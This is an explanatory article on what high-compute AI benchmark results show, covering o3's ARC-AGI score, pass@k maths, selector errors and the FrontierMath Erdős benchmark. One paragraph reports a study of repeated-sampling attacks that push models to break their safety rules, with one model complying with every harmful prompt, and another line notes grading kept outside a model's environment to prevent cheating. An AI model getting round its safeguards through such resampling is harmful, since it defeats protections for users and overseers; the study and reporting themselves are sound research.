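# What high-budget AI results show: existence proofs or practical capability

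## What is a high-budget result, and what are the two readings of it?

A high-budget result is a published score or achievement that an AI system reached with far more computing per task than it normally gets in use. The best-known case is from December 2024, when ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI language model that reasons at length before it answers. At the higher of two settings, o3 used about 172 times as much computing as at the lower one and scored 87.5%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5%. François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, reported the test in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and researchers have argued since about what a score that takes so much computing is worth.

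On the existence-proof reading, such a result shows that an ability is achievable and will soon require only a small budget. On the search-and-selection reading, the result comes mainly from making many attempts and having a way to choose among them, and a prospective user can learn little from it about ordinary use.

### Where the extra computing goes

A language model handles text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Writing each token takes another pass through the model's network, so the cost grows with the length of what the model writes. The computation used to run the model is called inference compute, or test-time compute. Training compute is what the developer uses earlier to make the model. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared training to the years an employee spends learning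 skills, and inference to the time the employee gets for each task. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference again with every answer. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, discusses how long that burden lasts.

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer. Before answering, the model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers now train models to make good use of long chains. The idea is older than language models. Liu's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a lecture by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, reports that programs for poker and Go also gained a great deal from planning during play.

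A developer can also run the model many times on the same task and keep one of the answers. Each complete attempt is a sample, and whatever picks the final answer is the selector. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* calls this procedure sampling-based search. The choice of selector matters a lot, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) surveys the main types. A majority vote works when many samples can arrive at the same answer, such as a number, but helps little with an essay. A second model can rank the candidates, though the benefit levels off as the number of samples grows. For computer programs, a test suite can accept or reject each candidate, but gaps in the tests let some faulty programs through. A proof checker, which verifies a formal mathematical proof line by line, never accepts a false proof, but most fields have no equivalent.

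High-budget results also come from long runs in a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In a coding scaffold, a model can edit files, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, for hours if the budget allows. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, used such runs to produce its widely cited graphs. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, complained that the graphs lack a key piece of information, the cost of the work.

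Developers combine these methods. The o3 preview, for example, had separate settings for reasoning effort and the number of samples. ARC Prize observed across the major reasoning systems that combining methods raises accuracy but sharply reduces efficiency. By Ord's count, reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*, the preview at its more expensive setting made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt. That comes to about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

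### What a score counts

Several numbers can describe a model's performance on the same test. The simplest is pass@1, the share of tasks that a single sample solves. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of tasks for which at least one of k samples is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which one.

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 programming problems with one sample each, so its pass@1 is 30%. Given 100 samples per problem, it produces at least one correct program for 70 of them, so its pass@100 is 70%. But a user who can't tell which programs are correct does not get 70 working programs. If the user selects programs with a test suite that misses some bugs, they might get 50 working programs, along with a few faulty ones that passed the tests. A headline could report the result as 30%, 50% or 70%.

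Cost per task is the money spent on inference for one benchmark task, whether or not the system solves it. For an unreleased model it is an estimate, and sometimes a shaky one. ARC Prize has twice repriced the o3 preview using the rates of other OpenAI models. After the first revision Ord (2025) remarked in a thread that people had assured him the price would quickly fall, and that it had instead gone up tenfold. (The estimate had gone up; nobody was yet buying the model.)

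Deployed performance is how well a system does at the settings, prices and reliability that ordinary users get. It can differ from the headline score for reasons unrelated to sampling, such as when a company releases a different version of the model from the one it showed, or when users bring messier tasks than the benchmark contains.

### What an existence proof is

In mathematics, an existence proof establishes that an object with some property exists, but it need not produce the object. A standard example is the proof that an irrational number, one that no fraction of whole numbers can express, can give a rational result when raised to an irrational power. Let q be √2 to the power √2. If q is rational, then √2 raised to the power √2 is an example. If q is irrational, then q raised to the power √2 is an example, because the two exponents multiply to 2 and √2 squared is 2, which is rational.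 One of these two pairs of numbers must work, but the proof doesn't establish which.

Mathematicians call this kind of proof non-constructive. A constructive proof exhibits the object or gives a method for finding it, and sometimes mathematicians find one later. For example, John Nash proved in 1951 that games have the equilibria now named after him, and a constructive approach followed in 1962.

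A method can work in principle but take too long to be usable. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, points out in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that going through them all would take longer than the age of the universe. DeepMind's AlphaFold system learned patterns from about 150,000 known structures and now proposes a plausible shape within seconds.

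The phrase has a looser sense in AI. In the same conversation, Hassabis calls the human brain the only known existence proof that general intelligence is possible. The brain resembles a non-constructive proof because it doesn't show us how to build a machine that does the same. Others apply the phrase to AI products. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview with Brown, has a chapter titled "The Deep Research Existence Proof for Unverifiable Domains". Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that writes reports from web sources, and an unverifiable domain is one where no automatic check can separate right answers from wrong ones.

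A high-budget result shows more than the brain does, because somebody has built the system and run it. In that respect it is closer to a constructive proof, even if the company keeps the method secret. But one success doesn't show how soon the price will fall, if it falls at all. A procedure that costs thousands of dollars per puzzle might cost cents in two years or stay expensive for decades.

### Four claims that can be tested separately

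Each reading joins two claims that need not stand or fall together:

- (a) The ability is reachable with present methods.
- (b) It will soon be cheap.
- (c) The score is mainly due to search and selection.
- (d) The score is a poor guide to deployed performance.

The existence-proof reading consists of (a) and (b), and the search-and-selection reading consists of (c) and (d). Chollet's report on o3 contains elements of all four. He called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and described a system that could adapt to tasks it had never met, which is a strong form of (a). He told readers to plan for such abilities to become competitive with human work fairly soon, which is (b). He conjectured that o3 works by searching through possible chains of thought, presumably with another model judging them, which is close to (c), though he denied that brute force alone explained the numbers. In line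 with (d), he noted that a person would solve one of the puzzles for about $5, while even the cheaper o3 setting cost about $27, and that o3 still failed on some very easy tasks.

One result can both show that a capability is reachable (a) and be a poor guide to ordinary use (d), as happened with o3. When OpenAI released a model under that name in April 2025, ARC Prize measured 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting on the same benchmark. The preview had still solved the puzzles, but a customer who relied on its 87.5% score would have been badly misled about the product. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested as the preview, so the drop can't be attributed to the smaller budget alone, but users got the lower performance whatever the cause.

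Much of the real dispute is therefore about (b) and (c).

People disagree about how fast the price of a capability falls. Ben Cottier, who studied the question with colleagues at Epoch AI, leans towards the existence-proof reading. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025), he was fairly confident that a capability gets much cheaper soon after it first appears at the frontier, but unsure that the recent pace would last. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) went further, predicting that any existing capability would become very cheap soon if price trends held.

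Ord leans the other way on parts of the question, but he accepts that prices fall. In January 2025 he assumed a decline of about fourfold a year, which would close a thousandfold gap in cost in five years. He concluded that o3's more expensive setting gave a glimpse of what the lower amount would buy in 2030, and that people were wrong to read it as three months of progress. Epoch AI, replying to him a year later on a related argument, put the decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year, which would close the same gap in about 3 to 4.3 years. The two estimates are closer than the tone of the argument suggests, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as "soon".

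All these figures track the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. Epoch AI acknowledges that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. The price of reaching a score may therefore fall faster than the price of the ability the score is meant to measure.

Claim (c) is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as search. If search means only taking many samples and picking one, o3 is a poor example. The preview already scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, and the other thousand or so added about twelve points. Chollet also said that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to such scores. If a long chain of thought with false starts and backtracking also counts as search, the claim is far more plausible for o3, but it then applies to reasoning models in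 ordinary use too and no longer distinguishes the expensive run.

Ord wrote that a cost that grows exponentially with each further step in the score is typical of brute force, and that OpenAI's published charts for o1, the predecessor of o3, showed this pattern. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but complained that the published data could not show by how much.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, offer narrower support for the search-and-selection reading. With Benedikt Stroebl, they showed that when weaker models resample until their programs pass an incomplete test suite, the apparent gains are unlikely to carry over to real-world performance. Their analysis excludes the training methods behind the o1 series, and they do not claim that resampling is the main way developers scale inference. Their finding therefore bears on (c) and (d) only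 for resampling with this kind of selector.

Even a score that comes entirely from search could become cheap to achieve. Once an expensive system has produced good solutions, a developer can train a smaller model to imitate them, and Epoch AI lists this among the reasons why prices fall. Stroebl and colleagues warn, however, that if an imperfect selector chooses the training examples, some of its mistakes end up in the data. So (c) does not refute (b), but any forecast about price has to account for the quality of the selector.

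Separating the model's contribution from the budget's requires scores for each system at several budgets. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes evaluating models by curves of performance against compute, because a single score doesn't show how much compute was used to get it. Ord asked for nearly the same chart, with added lines for brute force and human performance. The chart that accompanied the o3 preview did not isolate the model's contribution, because it never showed o1 and o3 at the same cost per task and because OpenAI had trained the preview on part of the benchmark's public training set.

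## How does more computing at run time raise a score?

Claim (c) is that a high-budget score comes mainly from search and selection. It is easiest to test on repeated sampling, because a short formula gives the effect of a bigger budget.

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving a particular task every time it tries, and that the tries are independent. Its chance of failing once is 1 − p, and its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k samples is right is whatever remains:

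pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent sample has a 50% chance of being right, four samples include a right answer 94% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it takes about 230 samples to reach 90%, and the chance of still having no right answer after 1,024 samples is about 1 in 30,000. If the chance is zero, taking more samples doesn't help, though a developer may be able to raise the chance by further training.

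Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate pass@k from a larger batch. They draw N samples, count the correct ones, and calculate how often k samples picked at random from the batch would include at least one correct sample.

### Why coverage climbs with the logarithm of the budget

Much of the later work on repeated sampling builds on *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study by Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues. The team drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming, and up to 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from software projects on GitHub.

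Coverage rose on all five benchmarks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite with one sample and 56% with 250, at a time when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems. But no Pythia model solved any of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. The team suspected that the models had seen too little code in training.

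When the team plotted coverage against the number of samples on a logarithmic scale, the result was often close to a straight line, with each tenfold increase in samples adding roughly the same number of points. This seems at odds with the formula, in which the chance of failing any one task shrinks exponentially.

Total coverage climbs steadily because the tasks vary in difficulty. On a single task, coverage rises from 10% to 90% as the number of samples k grows about 22-fold, and it passes the middle of that range near k = 1/p. So a task with p = 0.1 is usually solved at around ten samples, one with p = 0.01 at around a hundred, and one with p = 0.001 at around a thousand. If a benchmark has similar numbers of tasks at each of these levels, every tenfold increase in k adds a similar number of newly solved tasks.

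In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed when the negative logarithm of coverage falls as a power law, k^(−b), where k is the number of samples. This quantity is nearly equal to the share of unsolved tasks once that share is small. It follows the power law if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), where p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt, and under mild assumptions only if so. A smaller b means more very hard tasks and slower progress. Ten times as many samples cut the unsolved share to a tenth when b = 1, but only to about half when b = 0.3.

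The team checked this on the earlier study's maths data and on attempts to get models to break their safety rules. Results on individual problems followed the exponential, while the averages mostly followed the power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful prompt within the budget. Because none of the prompts was nearly impossible, its curve rose faster than any power law.

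A forecaster can use this to predict the result of a large run from a small one, by estimating how p varies across tasks. On synthetic data, the team's method needed 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute than fitting a line to the coverage curve. Putting only the average success rate into the formula overstates coverage. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that any spread in difficulty puts real coverage below the figure calculated from the average.

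### One set of samples, three scores

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and p is the model's chance of solving a task with one sample. For 40 tasks p = 0.5, for 30 p = 0.01, and for the last 30 p = 0. With one sample per task, the model solves on average 20 tasks in the first group and 0.3 in the second, so its pass@1 is about 20%. With 1,024 samples per task, it gets at least one right answer on nearly every task in the first two groups, so its pass@1,024 is about 70%. More samples can't raise coverage above 70%, because the model has no chance of solving the remaining 30 tasks.

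Only a perfect selector would deliver the full 70%. Suppose the user takes a majority vote instead. On the 40 easier tasks, half the samples agree on the right answer, and it wins as long as the other half disagree among themselves. On the 30 harder tasks the right answer turns up about ten times in 1,024, so any mistake that the model makes more often than that will beat it. If wrong answers cluster in this way on the harder tasks, the vote scores about 40%. (If the wrong answers on the easier tasks also all agreed with one another, the vote there would be a coin toss and the score would drop back to about 20%.)

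Real models show much the same gap. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per MATH problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried picking the answers by majority vote and with reward models, which are trained to score answers. The method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% correct.

Bay and Yearick explain why majority-vote scores stop rising as samples are added. The vote settles on the model's most common answer, usually within a few dozen samples, so the score can't rise above the share of tasks on which that answer is right. On the other tasks, extra samples only make the wrong answer more likely to win. A high majority-vote score is therefore better evidence about the model than an equally high coverage score, because the vote succeeds only where the right answer is already the model's most common one.

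### When the selector makes mistakes

Many practical selectors, such as test suites, fall somewhere between a vote and an answer key. Suppose a task has p = 0.01, and the tests accept every right program and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, 100 are right and all of them pass, but so do 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 17% of the 595 accepted programs are right. Drawing more samples doesn't change that percentage, because it adds right and wrong programs in the same proportion. Screening for rare diseases has the same problem, since even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

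Iyengar gives a formula for the whole curve. If the user submits one of the accepted samples at random, the chance of success after N samples is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that the selector accepts it at all. Here a = 0.01 and s = 0.0595. The user succeeds 1% of the time with one sample, 8% with ten and 17% with a hundred. With 1,024 samples it is still 17%, although the batch now almost certainly contains a right program.

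A better selector would help far more than a bigger batch. Cutting the share of wrong programs that pass from 5% to 0.5% would raise the limit from 17% to 67%. Wrongly rejecting right answers matters too. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that automatic checkers for maths benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid responses. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting some right ones only means that more samples are needed. But if it accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects half the right ones, the limit falls from 17% to 9%.

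On the imaginary benchmark, the choice of selector has these effects:

| How the user gets an answer | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Majority vote over 1,024 samples | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 1,024 samples, tests accept 5% of wrong answers | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| 1,024 samples, perfect checker | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The faulty tests barely beat the vote, and they do harm on the 30 impossible tasks. They eventually accept a wrong answer to every one of those tasks, whereas the perfect checker returns no answer.

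Stroebl and colleagues, whose paper first circulated under the title *Inference Scaling fLaws*, measured the problem on two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then ran them through much larger hidden test suites. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For several models, the share of accepted programs that worked was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample, so no amount of resampling with those tests could have raised them to GPT-4o's level.

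The team then assigned a penalty to faulty programs. When the penalty was four times the value of a working program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computing. The risk grows with each attempt because a model solves the easy tasks in its first few tries, leaving mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

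These exercises are small, and the effect came largely from a subset with poor tests, so the exact figures may not apply to other software. But the ceiling applies to any selector that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Later work has confirmed the ceiling and examined the selector's errors more closely. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass the tests on HumanEval, MBPP and a set of programming-contest problems, and found that stronger models write fewer wrong programs but a larger share of those pass. With selectors that give a score instead of a yes or no, this increase depended on where the user set the pass mark. Iyengar proposes measuring the selector's errors on a small set of tasks with known answers before deciding how to allocate the computing budget. Across several allocation problems, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every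 fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one problem.

Checking each answer more times is a less dependable remedy, because the checks tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems. Stroebl and colleagues had used tests written by people and left open what would happen with tests written by a model. *Verification Trap* (2026) partly answers this for programming tasks that contain a false premise, using a fixed pool of 64 candidate programs and increasing the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30. On one benchmark, the extra tests barely changed how often a wrong program was picked when a right one was available, and on the other they reduced it slightly.

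### What guessing alone would score

Lucky guesses also raise coverage. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and the chance of at least one right answer in ten guesses is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. A guesser could therefore expect a pass@10 of 94% on a test of such questions without reading them.

Open-ended questions can have the same weakness if the range of answers is narrow. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common source of AI benchmarks, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses include the right one 64% of the time. Luck may also explain part of Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH, where many answers are short numbers. A proof or a working program is much harder to produce by chance, unless it is very short.

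Evaluators can guard against lucky answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects. When they assessed which tasks each model could solve, they counted a task only if at least two independent runs had solved it.

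### Where the selector's information comes from

OpenAI's o3 preview drew 1,024 samples per puzzle at its expensive setting. Picking one of them takes ten yes-or-no answers, each of which halves the list, so a selector can supply up to 10 bits of information. It needs to supply about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the fraction of samples that are right. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 6.6 bits at p = 0.01.

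A majority vote uses only the model's own answers, while a test suite, a proof checker or an answer key adds information from outside the model. Some of this outside help is also available in ordinary use. A mathematician, for example, can run the same proof checker as the benchmark did. But only the people who run a benchmark have its answer key, so a score that depends on the key will overstate what a user gets.

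McFadyen and colleagues measured how much outside information can add to a score. They let six leading models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, submit repeated answers to the same task. After each submission, the model received either feedback on whether it was right or only confirmation that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points with the feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of larger software tasks, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The other three benchmarks showed no significant effect on success.

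Even the figures without feedback include some outside help. The team counted a run as correct if any of its submissions was right, so the benchmark's grading determined which answer counted. When the team counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ran GPT-4o on the puzzles that ARC Prize later used to test o3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-4o wrote 2,048 programs for each puzzle, and ordinary software checked them against the example pairs. This brought the score to 43%. With ARC Prize's standard prompt, GPT-4o scored 9% on the public puzzles and 5% on a more protected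 set.

Greenblatt's result is about as clear a case of search and selection as the field has produced. The selector could supply up to 11 bits of information from outside the model. That information came from the puzzle itself, so Greenblatt had no more of it than a person solving the puzzle would. The gain did not come only from the number of samples. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) notes that Greenblatt also had language models find and repair mistakes in the most promising failed programs.

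GPT-4o supplied the candidates that the selector chose from. Yet ARC Prize reports that basic enumeration of programs, with no language model, had reached up to 50% years earlier. *ARC Prize 2024* concluded that searches guided by a language model did not yet decisively beat unguided ones on comparable budgets. A score of 43% on these puzzles was therefore weak evidence of anything special about GPT-4o, even though the model scored poorly without the search.

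Greenblatt's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs, and ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark by brute force would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, nearly 50,000 times as many as Greenblatt used. Ord saw the same logarithmic pattern in OpenAI's charts for its reasoning model o1, so an outsider can't tell from the shape of such a curve whether a system is sampling many answers or thinking longer about one.

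### Longer reasoning compared with more samples

When a model reasons for a long time and then gives a single answer, no outside selector chooses among its attempts. The model may try three approaches and keep the third, but it has to detect on its own that the first two failed. Longer reasoning can raise p in the formula, and the user benefits without needing a selector. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) also applies the pass@k formula to extra rounds of reasoning, but warns that the independence assumption may fail there, since each step depends on the ones before.

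Researchers have compared the two methods at equal budgets, with conflicting results. In experiments with three small reasoning models, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that pushing a model to keep thinking could lower its accuracy, and that splitting a budget of 16,000 tokens among parallel attempts worked better. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the reverse for a Qwen3 model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Repeatedly refining one answer beat voting among parallel answers by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

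The type of task explains some of the disagreement. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that parallel voting did better, but it tested three models on competition mathematics, where many attempts can arrive at the same number. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long tasks that a model must carry out step by step, and found that voting with the same number of tokens produced much smaller gains than reasoning. The methods also differ. Prompting a model to continue after it has finished, or to answer again, is different from letting a model trained to reason decide how long to think.

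McFadyen and colleagues tested stronger models with much larger budgets, comparing one long run with ten shorter ones at the same total of 5 to 30 million tokens. They scored the short runs by pass@10, which is equivalent to having a perfect selector choose among them. Even so, ten runs beat one by only 2.8 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and by 6.3 points on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The gains were much larger on question-and-answer benchmarks, at 18.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28.3 on a set of medical conversations.

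Ten short runs easily beat one long run only where a single attempt can be short. This suggests that search, in the sense of drawing many samples and picking one, is not the main source of high-budget scores. Newer models also tended to gain less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The team had only twelve FrontierMath problems, but Opus 4.6 also did worse with ten short runs on the 86 tasks of TerminalBench.

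## What does one expensive success prove?

One genuine success is enough to prove claim (a), that an ability is reachable with present methods. A failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is out of reach, since another attempt, a bigger budget or a repaired tool might have worked.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which AI developers now use as test cases. *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, reports that all sixteen runs on Erdős problem 125 ended in timeout errors in the proof-checking software. Yet a Google DeepMind system using the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already settled the problem, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

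Failures put an upper limit on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If K independent attempts all fail, p is unlikely to be above about 3/K, because a higher p would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this rule to tasks that a model fails 128 times in a row, and puts p below about 2.3%. After only three failures, p could still be as high as 63% by the exact formula.

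One success doesn't reveal much about the rate either. If a system succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180. But the success does show that p is above zero, which is all (a) requires.

### What it means to have a capability

Whether a system has an ability if it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts depends on what "ability" means. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. People who know English grammar still get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses, because it exceeds their working memory.

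*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to AI, drawing on research with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Sometimes a fairer test confirms that the ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax.

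Because of this distinction, it matters why the system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts fails the other 999 times. If the model found the right argument every time but usually ran out of budget while writing it up, it has the competence. If it went wrong in hundreds of different ways and one attempt happened to come out right, it has little competence. The success rate is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the failed attempts to tell which occurred. An enthusiast can also abuse the distinction by blaming any failure on a performance constraint. The infant researchers justified their conclusion by removing the constraint and showing that the behaviour changed.

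Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a stricter test. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. By this test, a novice who hits the bullseye once in 1,000 throws can't hit the bullseye, and a model that succeeds with probability p = 0.001 doesn't have the capability.

The answer changes if the system includes more than the model. A system that gives the same model 5,000 independent attempts and checks them with a perfect proof checker succeeds 99.3% of the time, so the system has the capability even though the model alone lacks it.

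An evaluator can report a number for each of the two senses instead of choosing between them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a ceiling, which is the same as coverage, and a floor, which counts the tasks that a model solves on every attempt. Claim (a) is about the ceiling. In one invented example, the ceiling is 90% and the floor is zero, so the model can solve most of the tasks but none of them reliably.

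### What has to be ruled out first

A lucky guess can look like a success. HorizonMath, a benchmark of unsolved problems, accepts a proposed formula if it matches a known number to high precision, but says that accepted formulas are best treated as conjectures until someone proves them. Requiring a proof makes success by luck much less likely. For example, mathematicians know that the minimum number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour is 5, 6 or 7. Someone who picks one of these at random has a one-in-three chance of being right, but almost no chance of also guessing a valid proof.

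Besides the selector errors described earlier, a grader can accept a correct answer to the wrong question. Lean, a programming language for proofs, has its own proof checker, but as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct and non-trivial solution to Erdős problem 75 as it appeared on the main website for these problems. The website had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated the problem there.

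The best-known embarrassment involved answers that had already been published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of a solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" on the site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection, also had to drop a problem after a review found the answer in the literature.

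A model may also reproduce a solution from its training data without citing it, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They found that one of the solved problems in their study closely resembled a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

Human help is harder to measure, because people are nearly always involved somewhere. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents that problem as the first that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. The paper reports that in January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, but the problem was worded so vaguely that nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. Two days later Aristotle produced a formal proof based on an answer from GPT-5.2 Pro. No person seems to have supplied the argument, but people chose the systems and passed the output of one to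 the other. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

Some failures also go unreported. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". A checked proof remains a proof however many attempts came before it, so unreported failures don't cast doubt on (a) when the result is a checked proof. But they prevent outsiders from estimating p, and they do cast doubt on (a) where a lucky guess can pass for a success.

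Finally, the tested system has to be the one that people think it is. With o3, customers got a different model.

### FrontierMath Erdős

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a benchmark that deals with most of these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website, looking for the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. At a minimum, a human solution had to be worthy of a paper in a high-level journal. To solve a conjecture, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean.

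Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It had no human guidance or internet access, but it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The checking software accepted a proof only if it established exactly the supplied statement from Lean's standard axioms. This software ran outside the model's working environment to guard against cheating.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

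Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, less systematically and often with larger budgets. Across all attempts Astra solved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
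| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. In a set such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set with n members must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no fixed fraction works, because for any fraction there are larger sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

The benchmark run's 68 attempts, at $300 each, cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 for each of the two solutions, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five solutions (calculated). The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600 in total, some 2% of the money (calculated), and nearly all the rest was spent on attempts that failed.

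The $10,000 figure needs a small qualification because Epoch AI metered the run at an older model's prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, which turned out to be about twice as high, so the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. With that disproof included, the full run produced three solutions for about $37,000, which works out to roughly $12,000 each.

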